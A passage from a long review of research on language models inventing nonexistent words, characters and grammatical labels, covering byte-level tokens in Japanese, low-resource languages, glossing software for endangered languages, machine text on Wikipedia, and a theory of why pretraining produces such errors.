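These characters are not strictly impossible. 陼 is in Unicode, the international standard list of characters, so it is well-formed in the same sense as the Irish *shraitheamar*. Some byte sequences, however, correspond to no character, and software usually displays a replacement symbol for them. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing pieces of characters can produce such sequences. These sequences are closer to a syntax error in code, while 保陼 is closer to `react-codeshift`, which also joins the start of one real name to the end of another.

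### How rare the merged characters are

To provoke this error, Iwamoto and Kanayama took pairs of common two-character words with related meanings and worked out which rare characters each pair could produce. They then asked models to describe Wikipedia topics whose titles contained one of those words. In 3,187 responses, they report a merged word from only one model, Elyza, a Japanese version of Llama 2, which mixed 音響 ("acoustics") with 音域 ("sound range").

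They found more on the web, in Japanese, Chinese and Korean, often on sites that said they used AI. One Japanese page about foreign tourists blended two words for "clear", and a Korean page blended "class" and "school". In every case the wrong character was the second one. They suggest this is because models write from front to back, but it may also be because their method considered only pairs of words with the same first character.

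The models that made the error had single tokens for only a few hundred Chinese characters (549 in GPT-3.5 and 701 in Llama 2 and Elyza). Granite, a Japanese model from IBM, had 5,663, and the researchers found no merged words in its output. That fits their explanation, because a model cannot mix up the bytes of a character that it writes as one token. But the error is so rare that not finding it in a few thousand texts is weak evidence.

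They also argue that Llama 2 had already learned 勤勠 in training, because its internal representations of 勤勠 and 勤務 were very similar. But the strings share five of their six bytes, so one would expect similar representations even if the model had never seen 勤勠.

Developers could prevent the error with constrained decoding, which Chen and colleagues used to stop models from inventing Java methods. After E9 99, the software would block every byte that does not complete a character on an approved list. The software would have to check bytes rather than whole characters. When Firestone and colleagues tested a constrained-decoding tool that checked characters, it crashed on all 100 requests for an emoji, but a new version that checked bytes never crashed. Developers could also change how text is stored before the model splits it. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) proposes an encoding based on writing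 systems that greatly reduces the number of tokens containing partial characters.

### Small tokens or too little text

A model can produce a merged character only if it writes characters in pieces, but writing in pieces does not by itself make the error common. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that its developers converted to write one byte at a time. When asked to copy 12,126 Chinese characters, including thousands of rare ones, it did no worse than the original model. However, copying is easier than composing, and the developers had trained the model on a dictionary of the same characters.

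Reading text in small pieces also does limited harm to a model's performance. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split Chinese exam questions into single characters, which lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score only from 77.8 to 74.2.

For ordinary words, the evidence points more strongly to a lack of training text. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, studied why models do worse on languages like Turkish than on languages like English. Languages like Turkish build long words from many morphemes that each carry one meaning, while languages like English tend to pack several meanings into one ending. They measured performance mainly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

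In their sample of 22 languages, a token boundary fell on the morpheme boundary in 66.3% of words from Turkish-type languages and 53.3% of words from the others, so misplaced token boundaries do not explain the gap. Turkish-type languages needed about 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but the number of tokens had no measurable relation to perplexity. A third measure, how evenly a language's text uses the available tokens, explained only a small part of the gap.

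The amount of text explained more of the gap. The same content can take up to five times as many bytes in one language as in English, so files of equal size can hold different amounts of information. The developers of one set of models adjusted the training text for this. Those models had an average perplexity of 144 for Turkish-type languages and 133 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen conclude that the gap comes from the amount of data.

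That is probably right, though a difference of 8% remains. Perplexity per token is also an awkward measure here because, as Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) point out in *TildeOpen LLM*, it is not comparable between models that split text differently. It also doesn't count invented words. The Ukrainian and Arabic experiment is smaller but more direct, and its results agree. More text removed most of the nonexistent words, while new tokens mainly improved the grammar.

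Languages written in the Latin alphabet provide further support. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues counted invented words in Lithuanian and Latvian. They note that the models did better in Czech, and attribute this to the amount of Czech in the training text rather than to simpler grammar. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), researchers asked models for the plurals of made-up nouns. The models did significantly worse in Catalan than in the other languages tested, including Spanish, a close relative with many more speakers. Some of the errors were misspellings that people also produced, such as *fronjes* for *fronges*.

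The most successful models for small languages do not settle the question. *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (Nakvosas, Daniušis and Mulevičius, 2024) reports that the Lithuanian versions of Llama 2 that produced no invented words were trained on 14.8 billion tokens of additional text, mostly in Lithuanian. The paper does not make clear whether the tokens also changed.

Bergmanis and colleagues trained TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, with tokens chosen so that the same content takes about as many in Latvian as in German. They also gave smaller languages a larger share of the training. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in its Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Gemma 2. The editors counted made-up words together with other serious errors, so how often the model makes up words is unknown.

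### Current models

No one seems to have repeated the Ukrainian and Arabic count on a model from 2025 or 2026, or searched such a model's Japanese output for merged characters. The shortage of tokens had already eased by 2024. Unmodified Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, used 2.55 tokens per Ukrainian word, the same as Mistral 7B with its added tokens.

The closest recent measurement covers six Southeast Asian languages. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini write sentences and short paragraphs. They calculated the share of words missing from a dictionary of each language, and native speakers rated some of the texts for fluency from 1 to 5. In one condition the models received only a topic, and in another they also received 300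 words from the dictionary and three example texts.

| Language | Missing words, topic only | Missing words, with word list | Fluency, topic only | Fluency, with word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 1.5% | 0.1% | 4.67 | 4.54 |
| Indonesian | 2.8% | 1.4% | 4.99 | 4.97 |
| Javanese | 25.2% | 9.0% | 3.96 | 3.74 |
| Minangkabau | 37.0% | 6.4% | 3.50 | 4.32 |
| Acehnese | 41.3% | 6.4% | 3.07 | 4.34 |
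| Hitu | 83.6% | 6.0% | 1.79 | 3.39 |

The figures are averages for the three models, and the fluency ratings are for five-word sentences. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so the models did not have to assemble most letters from bytes. The share of missing words still rose steeply as the amount of available text fell.

Sinanta and colleagues treat the missing words as a sign that the models had drifted into another language. This is plausible because five of the six languages are spoken in Indonesia and share many words with Indonesian. The Javanese results are another reason not to treat the figures as the rate at which models invent words. With the word list, fewer words were missing from the dictionary, but speakers found the sentences slightly less natural. The dictionary mainly covers the Javanese of Yogyakarta, and the annotator the researchers consulted spoke a different dialect,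 so some of the missing words were probably real.

The low fluency rating for Hitu, the smallest of the languages, means the models almost certainly failed to write it most of the time. The word list was bound to reduce the share of missing words, since its words came from the same dictionary the researchers used to count them. But the rise in fluency from 1.79 to 3.39 was a real improvement. Jain and colleagues found a similar effect with rare functions, as GPT-4o made more valid calls when the prompt included the documentation.

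## Invented grammatical labels and machine-written text in endangered languages

A model can use only real words and still be wrong about grammar, for instance by labelling an English noun as ablative. Researchers have studied this much less than invented words. The clearest figures come from software that helps linguists document endangered languages by labelling the grammatical role of each part of a word. Researchers can compare these labels with a linguist's.

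### How linguists label the parts of a word

Linguists often record a language as interlinear glossed text. Under each sentence, they split the words into morphemes, write a label (a gloss) for each morpheme and add a translation. Alper, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *CWoMP*, give an example in Tsez, a language of Dagestan in southern Russia. The sentence means "Who licked the butter out of it?" and its last word is *ragäλin*:

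| Morpheme | *r-* | *agi* | *-a* | *-λin* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | IV | lick | Q | QUOT |

Lower-case labels give a meaning, and capitals give a grammatical role. IV shows that the verb agrees with a noun of the fourth class (Tsez sorts its nouns into classes, somewhat like German genders). Q marks a question, and QUOT marks reported speech.

Linguists share some conventions for these labels, but each project adapts them to its language, so no registry lists every valid label. A project's labels are like the function names in a company's private code. A model has to learn them from the project's own examples, which may be very few.

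### Labels absent from the training examples

GlossLM, a 2024 model with 582 million parameters, produces such labels automatically. It is a specialised model, not a chatbot. Its developers trained it on glossed text in many languages, and the version tested here had further training on each language it had to label. It builds labels piece by piece, so it can write one that no linguist has used. Alper and colleagues ran it on seven languages and, for each, counted the labels that did not occur in its training examples for that language.

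| Language | Training sentences | GlossLM's labels absent from training | Test morphemes absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84% | 44.6% |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07% | 6.4% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.31% | 4.2% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95% | 0.7% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02% | 6.9% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48% | 4.3% |

Not all the labels that Alper and colleagues call hallucinations are mistakes. The last column shows the percentage of morphemes in an average test sentence that were new to the model. In most of the languages the two percentages are close, which suggests that GlossLM tended to produce new labels when given new morphemes. That would also explain why Arapaho, with by far the most training text, has a higher rate than Nyangbo.

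Some of the new labels were correct. GlossLM labelled a Gitksan word "police", although no training example contained that label. The Gitksan word is a loan from English, and "police" also appeared in the sentence's translation. Alper and colleagues do not report how many of the other new labels were correct. In Gitksan most were probably wrong, since GlossLM labelled only 28.4% of the words correctly.

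The rates also combine labels for meaning with labels for grammar. In a Tsez sentence that means "'I can,' he answered", GlossLM produced the label "unable", which is an ordinary English word with the wrong meaning.

The best example of an invented grammatical label is PST.UW. Tsez has a past-tense form for events that the speaker did not witness, which linguists label PST.UNW, but GlossLM wrote PST.UW. In the same sentence, it wrote NEG.PRS.PTCP where the linguists use NEG.PRS.PRT. PTCP is a common abbreviation for "participle", so GlossLM may have learned it from another language's examples.

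Both mistakes concern notation more than grammar. GlossLM apparently identified the right category but gave it a label that the project does not use. A linguist could guess what PST.UW means, although a computer search for PST.UNW would miss the verb. GlossLM did not invent a word of Tsez in either case, since the labels described real words.

### Choosing labels from a list

CWoMP, the system that Alper and colleagues built, cannot write PST.UW because it chooses whole labels instead of spelling them. It keeps a list of every morpheme in its training examples, each paired with its label. One part of the system turns words and morphemes into vectors (lists of numbers) and learns to place each word near the morphemes it contains. For a new word, a second part repeatedly computes a vector and selects the nearest entry on the list, until it selects an entry that means "end". Constrained decoding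 restricts Java method names in a similar way.

If a morpheme is missing from the list, CWoMP substitutes the nearest entry. In the Tsez sentence where GlossLM wrote PST.UW, the list had no entry for the word meaning "rough", so CWoMP labelled it "living", while GlossLM labelled it correctly. The list prevents invented labels, but CWoMP sometimes puts a real label in the wrong place, and a linguist checking the output may find "living" harder to catch than PST.UW.

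The list helped most where the model had a moderate number of examples. In Lezgi, the error rate (roughly, the share of labels that need correcting) fell from 0.26 with GlossLM to 0.19 with CWoMP. In Gitksan, where GlossLM had written the most new labels, CWoMP labelled 24.7% of words correctly, slightly fewer than GlossLM. Blocking unknown labels could not make up for having only 31 example sentences. CWoMP also did worse in Uspanteko, where spelling varies. The word for "grandmother" is spelled *tiit'* in the training examples but *tit'* in the test sentences, so the system could not match it to the right entry.

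A linguist can add morphemes to the list without retraining the model. To estimate the benefit, Alper and colleagues added all the missing morphemes from the test sentences. The share of correct Gitksan words rose to 38.3%, and the Lezgi error rate fell to 0.14. These results are an upper limit, since in practice a linguist would not know in advance which morphemes were missing.

### Invented constructions in English

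GlossLM's mistakes do not show whether chatbots invent rules of grammar. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for invented constructions in English. A construction is a pattern that links a form to a meaning, such as the passive. They collected 100 sentences for each of five constructions and made up five technical names, including "the Reverted Focus construction". Each prompt gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six other sentences, and told it to pick the three that were instances of the construction. All seven sentences had the same structure, so there was no correct choice.

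GPT-4 almost always chose three sentences anyway. In 2,500 prompts, it replied only a handful of times that none of the sentences matched. In one of those replies, it invented a grammatical rule that the construction required certain features, including a possessive pronoun such as "theirs" as the subject of a subordinate clause and "a reverted or pronominalized NP" (noun phrase).

It is also a single reply to a misleading question. The researchers supplied the false name and told the model to output only three sentences, which left it little room to express doubt. The model accepted an invented name from the user, as in the requests Dasu and colleagues wrote.

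Dunn and Eida draw a stronger conclusion, that GPT-4 has constructions of its own that English speakers do not know. Their main evidence is that GPT-4 grouped the same sentences together 90% to 95% of the time, whatever the name or example in the prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they do not report a score for random sorting. Six sentences form 15 pairs, and 100 sentences form 4,950. If the researchers drew the sentences at random, most pairs that came up in a set of 100 prompts came up only once, and a pair that comes up once cannot be grouped inconsistently. If the score includes those pairs, random sorting would also score above 90%.

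Their second experiment used Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. An algorithm divided the sentences of each construction into two groups according to the model's internal representations. A classifier trained to tell the groups apart then scored 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. But the algorithm had formed the groups by separating the representations, so a classifier was almost bound to succeed.

Dunn and Eida partly intend their experiment as a warning to other researchers. Linguists use similar tests to check whether a model has learned a construction, and the experiment shows that such tests can confirm one that does not exist. That point is convincing, but the evidence that the models themselves contain invented grammar is much weaker.

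### Five words in 1,419 language varieties

The most extensive test of what a model presents as fact about small languages is already old. In *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?*, Nguyen and Anderson (2023) asked a version of GPT-3 to translate the words "eye", "fire", "sun", "moon" and "water" into and out of 1,419 languages and dialects. The model got all five words wrong for 85% of the varieties in one direction and 90% in the other. It got all five right for only 20 varieties in one direction and 29 in the other.

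Many of the wrong answers were real words from other languages. When asked for the Hawaiian word for "moon", GPT-3 gave *lua*, which is Portuguese, instead of *mahina*. It often answered with Indonesian words for other Austronesian languages (the family that includes Indonesian and Hawaiian) and with Swahili words for other languages in the Niger-Congo family of Africa. A wordlist made this way would look plausible to an outsider, but it would mainly reflect which languages had more text online. The study did not count how many of the answers were not words in any language.

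A wrong translation can still pass a check in which the model translates it back, because the model may make the same mistaken association in both directions. Nguyen and Anderson ran this check and found that the model was more consistent than accurate. For 608 varieties, at least one of its translations came back with the intended meaning, whether or not the word was right.

GPT-3 also made the opposite mistake and treated real words as nonexistent. When the researchers gave it a word and asked which language it came from, it answered in 40 cases that there was no such word. In other cases it named Sindarin, one of Tolkien's invented languages, or Wakanda, a fictional country. *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, an April 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, reports that a popular later chatbot described Fon as "a fictional language", though millions of people in and around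 Benin speak it. The reporter got the same result when repeating the question.

These errors do not show how current models behave. No one seems to have repeated the test on a model from 2026 or counted how often chatbots state false grammar rules for small languages. But the attempts at Hitu that Sinanta and colleagues collected in 2026 show that the problem has not disappeared.

### The closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia

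A chatbot's wrong answer may mislead only the person who asked. On a public website, it can mislead many readers, and developers may later collect it to train new models. A well-known case is the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, a language with about 57,000 speakers. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), the edition had some 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, who moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, began to manage it around 2021. He started by deleting nearly all of them.

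On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the committee's reasons. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine-written text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator, presumably Wehr, had to find and delete this text. The committee decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, a site for trial editions in new languages.

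Machine-written text was only part of the problem, because no more than one or two Greenlanders had contributed to the encyclopedia in two decades. A larger group of Greenlandic editors could have removed the nonsense or replaced it with better articles. The committee also noted an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It had to weigh the value of a nearly empty encyclopedia against the risk that people would mistake its contents for good Greenlandic.

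The trouble began before chatbots. The committee says the nonsense came first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and only later from tools such as Google Translate. Google Translate added Greenlandic in June 2024, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so neither can have written the articles that Wehr deleted in 2021. The committee does not say how much of the nonsense consisted of nonexistent words rather than real words in meaningless combinations.

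### Whether faulty text has harmed later models

The "doom spiral" in the title of MIT Technology Review's article is a feedback loop in which models learn from faulty Wikipedia articles and produce more faulty text, which people then add to Wikipedia. It is plausible that models learn from these articles, because Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text in some small languages. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, point out that developers have also used Wikipedia to train software that sorts web pages by language, so a bad edition could also affect which other pages enter a model's training data.

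No one seems to have shown that the Greenlandic articles made any later model worse. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the articles and one without. Tatariya and colleagues did something similar for other languages. They removed text in the wrong script, duplicate articles and near-duplicates from every Wikipedia edition except English. This eliminated 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters. In the Yorùbá edition, removing exact duplicates alone eliminated almost 60% of the articles, many of which contained just one word, *Ìtokasí* ("reference").

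The researchers then trained small models in 50 languages on the full and the filtered text and tested how well they sorted passages by topic. Most scores changed by less than five percentage points. In Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, bots wrote about 99% of the edition, and filtering raised the score by 12 points. In Acehnese it lowered the score by 12 points, probably because the edition has only 13,000 articles and filtering removed more than half. When the researchers instead added Acehnese to a larger model already trained on many languages, filtering raised its score by eight points. Poor text can therefore be better than too little text for a model trained from scratch, but worse for one already trained on other languages.

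These experiments provide little evidence about invented words. The filters remove repetition and foreign scripts, so a unique article full of nonsense in the right alphabet would pass. The models also classified text and answered multiple-choice questions instead of writing. A model could learn a nonexistent word from a bad article and still recognise that the article was about sport.

Machine translation was widespread in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia. A single user added more than a million articles, mostly by translating short English templates. In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) trained simple word models on three Arabic editions of Wikipedia and tested them on analogies such as "Cairo is to Egypt as Rabat is to Morocco", with the last word left for the model to fill in. With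 one common method, the model trained on the Standard Arabic edition got 53.9% right, compared with 13.9% for the model trained on the Egyptian edition.

That gap cannot be due to translation alone, because the Standard Arabic edition had 259 million words and the Egyptian one only 66 million. The Moroccan Arabic edition, which Alshahrani and colleagues consider more representative of native speakers, had fewer than a million words, and the model trained on it got 1.9% of the analogies right. The analogies also test knowledge of countries more than command of the language. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) recommends leaving the Egyptian template articles out of training data. This is sensible, but the analogy scores do not show how much harm the articles do.

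The closest evidence that faulty translations harm a model comes from a different kind of training data, the examples of tasks and answers that developers often use to teach a model to follow instructions. For small languages, developers may translate these examples from English by machine, as McInerney and colleagues did for Irish. *Unlocking the Potential of Model Merging for Low-Resource Languages* (2024) found that models trained on machine-translated examples did worse than models trained on English ones in every language tested, by 3.38% to 24.61%.

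The researchers asked native speakers of Uyghur and Tibetan to examine some of the translations, and the speakers often found irrelevant content and unwanted switches into other languages. These faults probably explain much of the decline, although the experiment had no third group of models trained on good human translations. The translations came from NLLB, an open translation model from 2022, so better translation models might do less damage. The researchers measured how well the trained models performed tasks, not whether they wrote more nonexistent words.

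## Invented words in English

Language models occasionally invent English words, even though developers train them on far more English than Irish, Ukrainian or Tsez. This suggests that a shortage of text isn't the only cause of invented words. The few reported cases in English come from technical writing.

### *Actorive*

In *"Actorive"??*, a May 2026 guest post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Rips describes a chatbot that kept using the adjective *actorive* in a discussion of grammar. It wrote, for example, that certain nouns for events resist "direct actorive eventuality recovery", which seems to mean that a reader cannot easily tell from the noun who did what. Rips did not find the word in the Oxford English Dictionary or in a Google search.

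When Rips asked whether *actorive* was a real word, the chatbot replied that it was not an established term and proposed replacements, including *agentive* and *actor-centered*. *Agentive* is the usual linguistic term for whoever performs an action, so the invention took the place of an existing word, as most of the Irish ones did. But in three sample phrases, the chatbot replaced *actorive* with *agent-centered*, *agent-preserving* and *participant-centered*, which differ in meaning, so *actorive* may never have had one definite meaning.

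*Actorive* adds *-ive* to *actor*, just as *agentive* adds it to *agent*. The grammatical terms *causative* and *stative* have the same ending. But the pattern is less regular than the Irish verb endings. Many English nouns in *-or* already have a partner in which *-ive* replaces *-or*, such as *creator* and *creative*. The partner of *actor* is *active*, which has other meanings. One commenter on the post would have expected *actorial*, because *-ive* usually follows a verbal stem. *Actorive* is easy to understand, but whether it is well-formed is debatable.

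Rips then asked the chatbot whether it had coined a new word. It replied that in a sense it had, by analogy with *agentive*, *causative*, *stative* and *performative*. Another commenter warned that a model's account of its own behaviour is among its least reliable outputs, and Rips agreed. The chatbot gave its explanation afterwards, in reply to a leading question, and nothing indicates that it had access to a record of how it had produced the word. The word's resemblance to *agentive* is better evidence because anyone can check it.

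Google's AI, by contrast, described *actorive* as "archaic or reconstructed" and connected it with mistranscribed Latin. The string does occur in Latin, as a form of *actor* with *-ve* ("or") attached, but that does not make it an English word, just as a package's presence on npm does not make it available on PyPI.

This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Rips printed only one of the sentences that contained the word, and the post does not name the model, although its byline credits Google's Gemini as co-author.

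### Other technical terms and the missing count

InsideHook's *Google's Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain* describes an error that came to light in 2025. A research paper on Med-Gemini, Google's medical model, mentioned the "basilar ganglia", which do not exist. The phrase blends the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, with the basilar artery. A neurologist noticed the error and told Google, which replied that "basilar" is a common mistranscription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data.

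If Google is right, the model copied a human mistake instead of making up a new one. *Basilar* and *ganglia* are also both real words, and only their combination is wrong, so the error resembles the pandas example in which a model gave `DataFrame` a parameter that belongs to `merge`.

No one seems to have published a current count of how often models write nonexistent English words, in technical text or elsewhere. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) measures the share of short sequences in a model's output that do not occur in its training text. About 8% of the two-item sequences from the Pythia models were new, compared with 5% in text that people wrote after the training text was collected. These figures do not show how often models invent words, because a new sequence can consist of familiar words.

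Linguists marked every nonexistent word by hand in Lithuanian and Latvian, and the same method would work for English, though it might need far more text. If a model invented one word in every 100,000, for example, readers would have to check about a million words to find ten.

### What the wug test measures

A model that writes *actorive* has to put an ending on a word that probably never had that ending in its training text. Psychologists have long tested people for the same ability. In Jean Berko's wug test, introduced in 1958, a child hears about a creature called a *wug* and has to complete the sentence "Now there are two ___". A child who says *wugs* cannot have memorised the word and must have learned how English plurals work. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies this logic to how language models choose between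 *a* and *an*, using made-up tokens instead of made-up words.

The test is to form the plural of *wug*, an invented word, so *wugs* is the right answer even though, like *actorive*, it is not an English word. The test therefore measures the ability that produces errors such as *actorive*, but not how often those errors occur.

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues gave a version of the test to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in English, German, Tamil and Turkish (*Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, 2023). For English, they changed one or two letters in 50 irregular verbs and asked for the past tense of each invented verb. An answer counted as correct if it was among the five that volunteers gave most often. GPT-3.5 scored between 58% and 83%, depending on the prompt. The average volunteer scored 88%, and a simple program that learns endings from examples scored 100%. GPT-3.5 did better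 in German, where its best score of 89% was about the same as the human average.

Some of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were real words, such as *did* as the past tense of *dedo*, *blushed* for *blus* and *fried* for *fride*. Weissweiler and colleagues call this "real word bias". It was strongest in English and German, so they suggest that it grows with the amount of training text in a language. That is plausible, because a model trained on more text has seen more words that resemble any given string. But they did not vary the amount of text, and the English test made the error more likely because every made-up verb was a letter or two away from a real one.

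In real word bias, a model replaces a nonexistent word with an existing one, which is the reverse of inventing a word. If models also do this when they write freely, the bias would tend to make invented words rarer in English than in languages with less text.

Models did better on an easier test. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested six models on the plurals of 30 made-up nouns in each of four languages, and gave the same test to 40 native speakers of each language. The English nouns were real ones with a different first consonant, such as *bocket* and *rospital*. English speakers got 84.8% right. Without BERT, an older type of model that failed in every language, the models did significantly better than the English speakers, and Mistral got every English plural right. This time it was people who substituted similar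 real words, such as *computer* for *fomputer*.

The result does not show that models know English plurals better than people do, because participants typed their answers, some on phones, and misspellings counted as errors. *Sungi* as the plural of *sungus* also counted as an error, although it follows the pattern of *fungus* and *fungi*. Newer models cannot fully explain the improvement since 2023, because GPT-3.5 took both tests. Adding *-s* to a noun is easier than choosing a past tense for a verb that looks irregular.

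### Rules or resemblance

A model could build a word like *actorive* by applying a general rule or by imitating particular words such as *agentive*. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which GPT-J does, an open model whose training text is public. They made up 200 adjectives and tested whether GPT-J was more likely to turn each into a noun with *-ity* or *-ness*. They compared its choices with those of two simpler programs, one that learns rules and one that compares a new word with stored words. They ran each program in two versions, one of which gave more weight to common words.

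The rule program chose *pepulativity* as the noun for *pepulative*. When the comparison program gave more weight to common words, it chose *pepulativeness*, because *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* 26 times. GPT-J also preferred *pepulativeness*.

The overall results are less decisive than this example. For adjectives in *-ive*, GPT-J agreed with the comparison program 68.8% of the time and with the better version of the rule program 66.2% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant. For adjectives in *-ous*, the gap was wider, 70.3% versus 65.7%.

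Real words provide better evidence. GPT-J preferred the attested noun more strongly when that noun was common, even for adjectives in *-ish*, which almost always take *-ness*. A rule that ignores individual words would not produce this difference. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J works by resemblance throughout. They did not test how it forms adjectives, so their conclusion is consistent with *actorive* but does not directly explain it.

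Twenty-two English speakers also said which nouns they preferred. GPT-4 chose the more popular noun for only 44% of the made-up adjectives in *-ive* and 40% of those in *-ous*, where chance would give about 50%. GPT-J, a much weaker model, scored 63% and 50%. GPT-4 could form new English words, but its preferences among them differed from those of native speakers.

Newer models readily coin words when a task calls for one, at least in Korean. *KoAGE* (2026) tested whether groups of four agents running on the same model would settle on a shared word for a concept that Korean speakers had already named with a new word. At least two agents in a group agreed on a word in 0% of cases with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20% with GPT-4o, and 100% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the newer models had a shared word, they nearly always kept using it, much as the chatbot in Rips's discussion did with *actorive*.

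### Made-up idioms and terms

In April 2025, people discovered that Google would explain sayings that nobody had ever used. When they searched for a made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning", Google often interpreted it in an AI Overview, a machine-written answer above the search results. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that Google interpreted "You can't lick a badger twice" to mean that nobody falls for the same trick again. When Engadget tried "You can't golf without a fish", Google suggested that a golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape". The software developer Simon Willison got an equally confident explanation of "A swan won't prevent a hurricane".

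The mistake was to present the badger saying as an established one, not to interpret an unfamiliar phrase. Someone hearing it for the first time might well understand it as the model did. As with the requests for nonexistent packages, the user supplied the invented item and the model accepted it.

Access to search results did not prevent the error. Android Authority noticed that the page explaining a made-up phrase also displayed a notice that there were no results for its exact wording. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* found that the answer for "milk the thunder" cited an article that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but did not contain the made-up phrase. Not every made-up phrase produced an explanation, and none of these reports measured how many did.

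Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) later ran a more systematic test in Persian. In *FFE-Hallu*, they asked six models about 200 fabricated idioms and proverbs. GPT-4.1 was fairly good at rejecting them, but most of the models had trouble telling them from real ones. In another part of the test, the models had to supply an idiom for a given meaning. For a person who feels superior to others, one model wrote the Persian for "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. This error is closer to *actorive* because the model supplied the phrase itself, although the task required it to give one.

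BullshitBench v2, a 2026 test of 88 model configurations, uses senseless combinations of real technical terms instead of invented words. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of the test's 100 questions, GPT-5.4 to 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% and GPT-4o-mini to 2%. Every question is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers. Still, the differences are too large to come from grading alone, which suggests that some developers have made their models much more willing to question a user's premise.

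The made-up terms in Jung and Gonen's test are a closer match for *actorive*, such as *affirmoxy*, which the researchers built from English legal terms. Two fluent English speakers found the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones. Larger models did not always do better. When asked what a nonexistent technical term meant, Llama 3 70B answered as if it were real 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the 8B version. The researchers also checked by hand 64 responses that had passed the test and found that 11 contained false claims about related subjects or mentioned other things that do not exist.

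Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often recognised that a term did not exist, presumably because the search found nothing. Without search, the models treated nonexistent terms and names much like rare real ones. Their rate of declining to answer about nonexistent items correlated strongly with their rate for rare items (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but only weakly with their rate for common ones (0.32). A model that has seen a technical term only a few times may therefore have little basis for distinguishing it from one that nobody has used.

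## Why models invent both names and words

Jung and Gonen found that models treat nonexistent terms much like rare real ones, which suggests that invented names and invented words could both come from gaps in the training text. The most developed theory of this kind is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper argues that the first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. A revised version with an added experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Most examples in the two papers are false facts, such as wrong birthdays, and neither paper examines invented packages or words, so applying the theory to those is an extrapolation.

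### Writing text and judging it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors such a model writes to its errors on an easier task, judging whether a given string is valid.

Suppose there is a finite set of plausible strings, of which V are valid and E are errors. Half of the judging test consists of valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half consists of errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every string a probability. If the probability is above 1/E, the model has judged the string valid, and otherwise it has judged it an error. The theorem is:

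error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that has a probability above 1/E and the share of the training text that does. For example, if a model misjudged 10% of the test, errors outnumbered valid strings by 100 to 1, and δ was 1%, at least 18% of the model's output would be wrong.

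The proof is fairly intuitive. If a model gives an error a high probability, it will sometimes write that error. If a well-calibrated model gives some valid strings a low probability, it must still produce low-probability strings about as often as they occur in the training text. Most low-probability strings are errors, so most of the ones it writes will be errors.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text to make more errors as a result of the errors in it. They also argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because training would tend to raise or lower all the high probabilities together if that improved the model's predictions.

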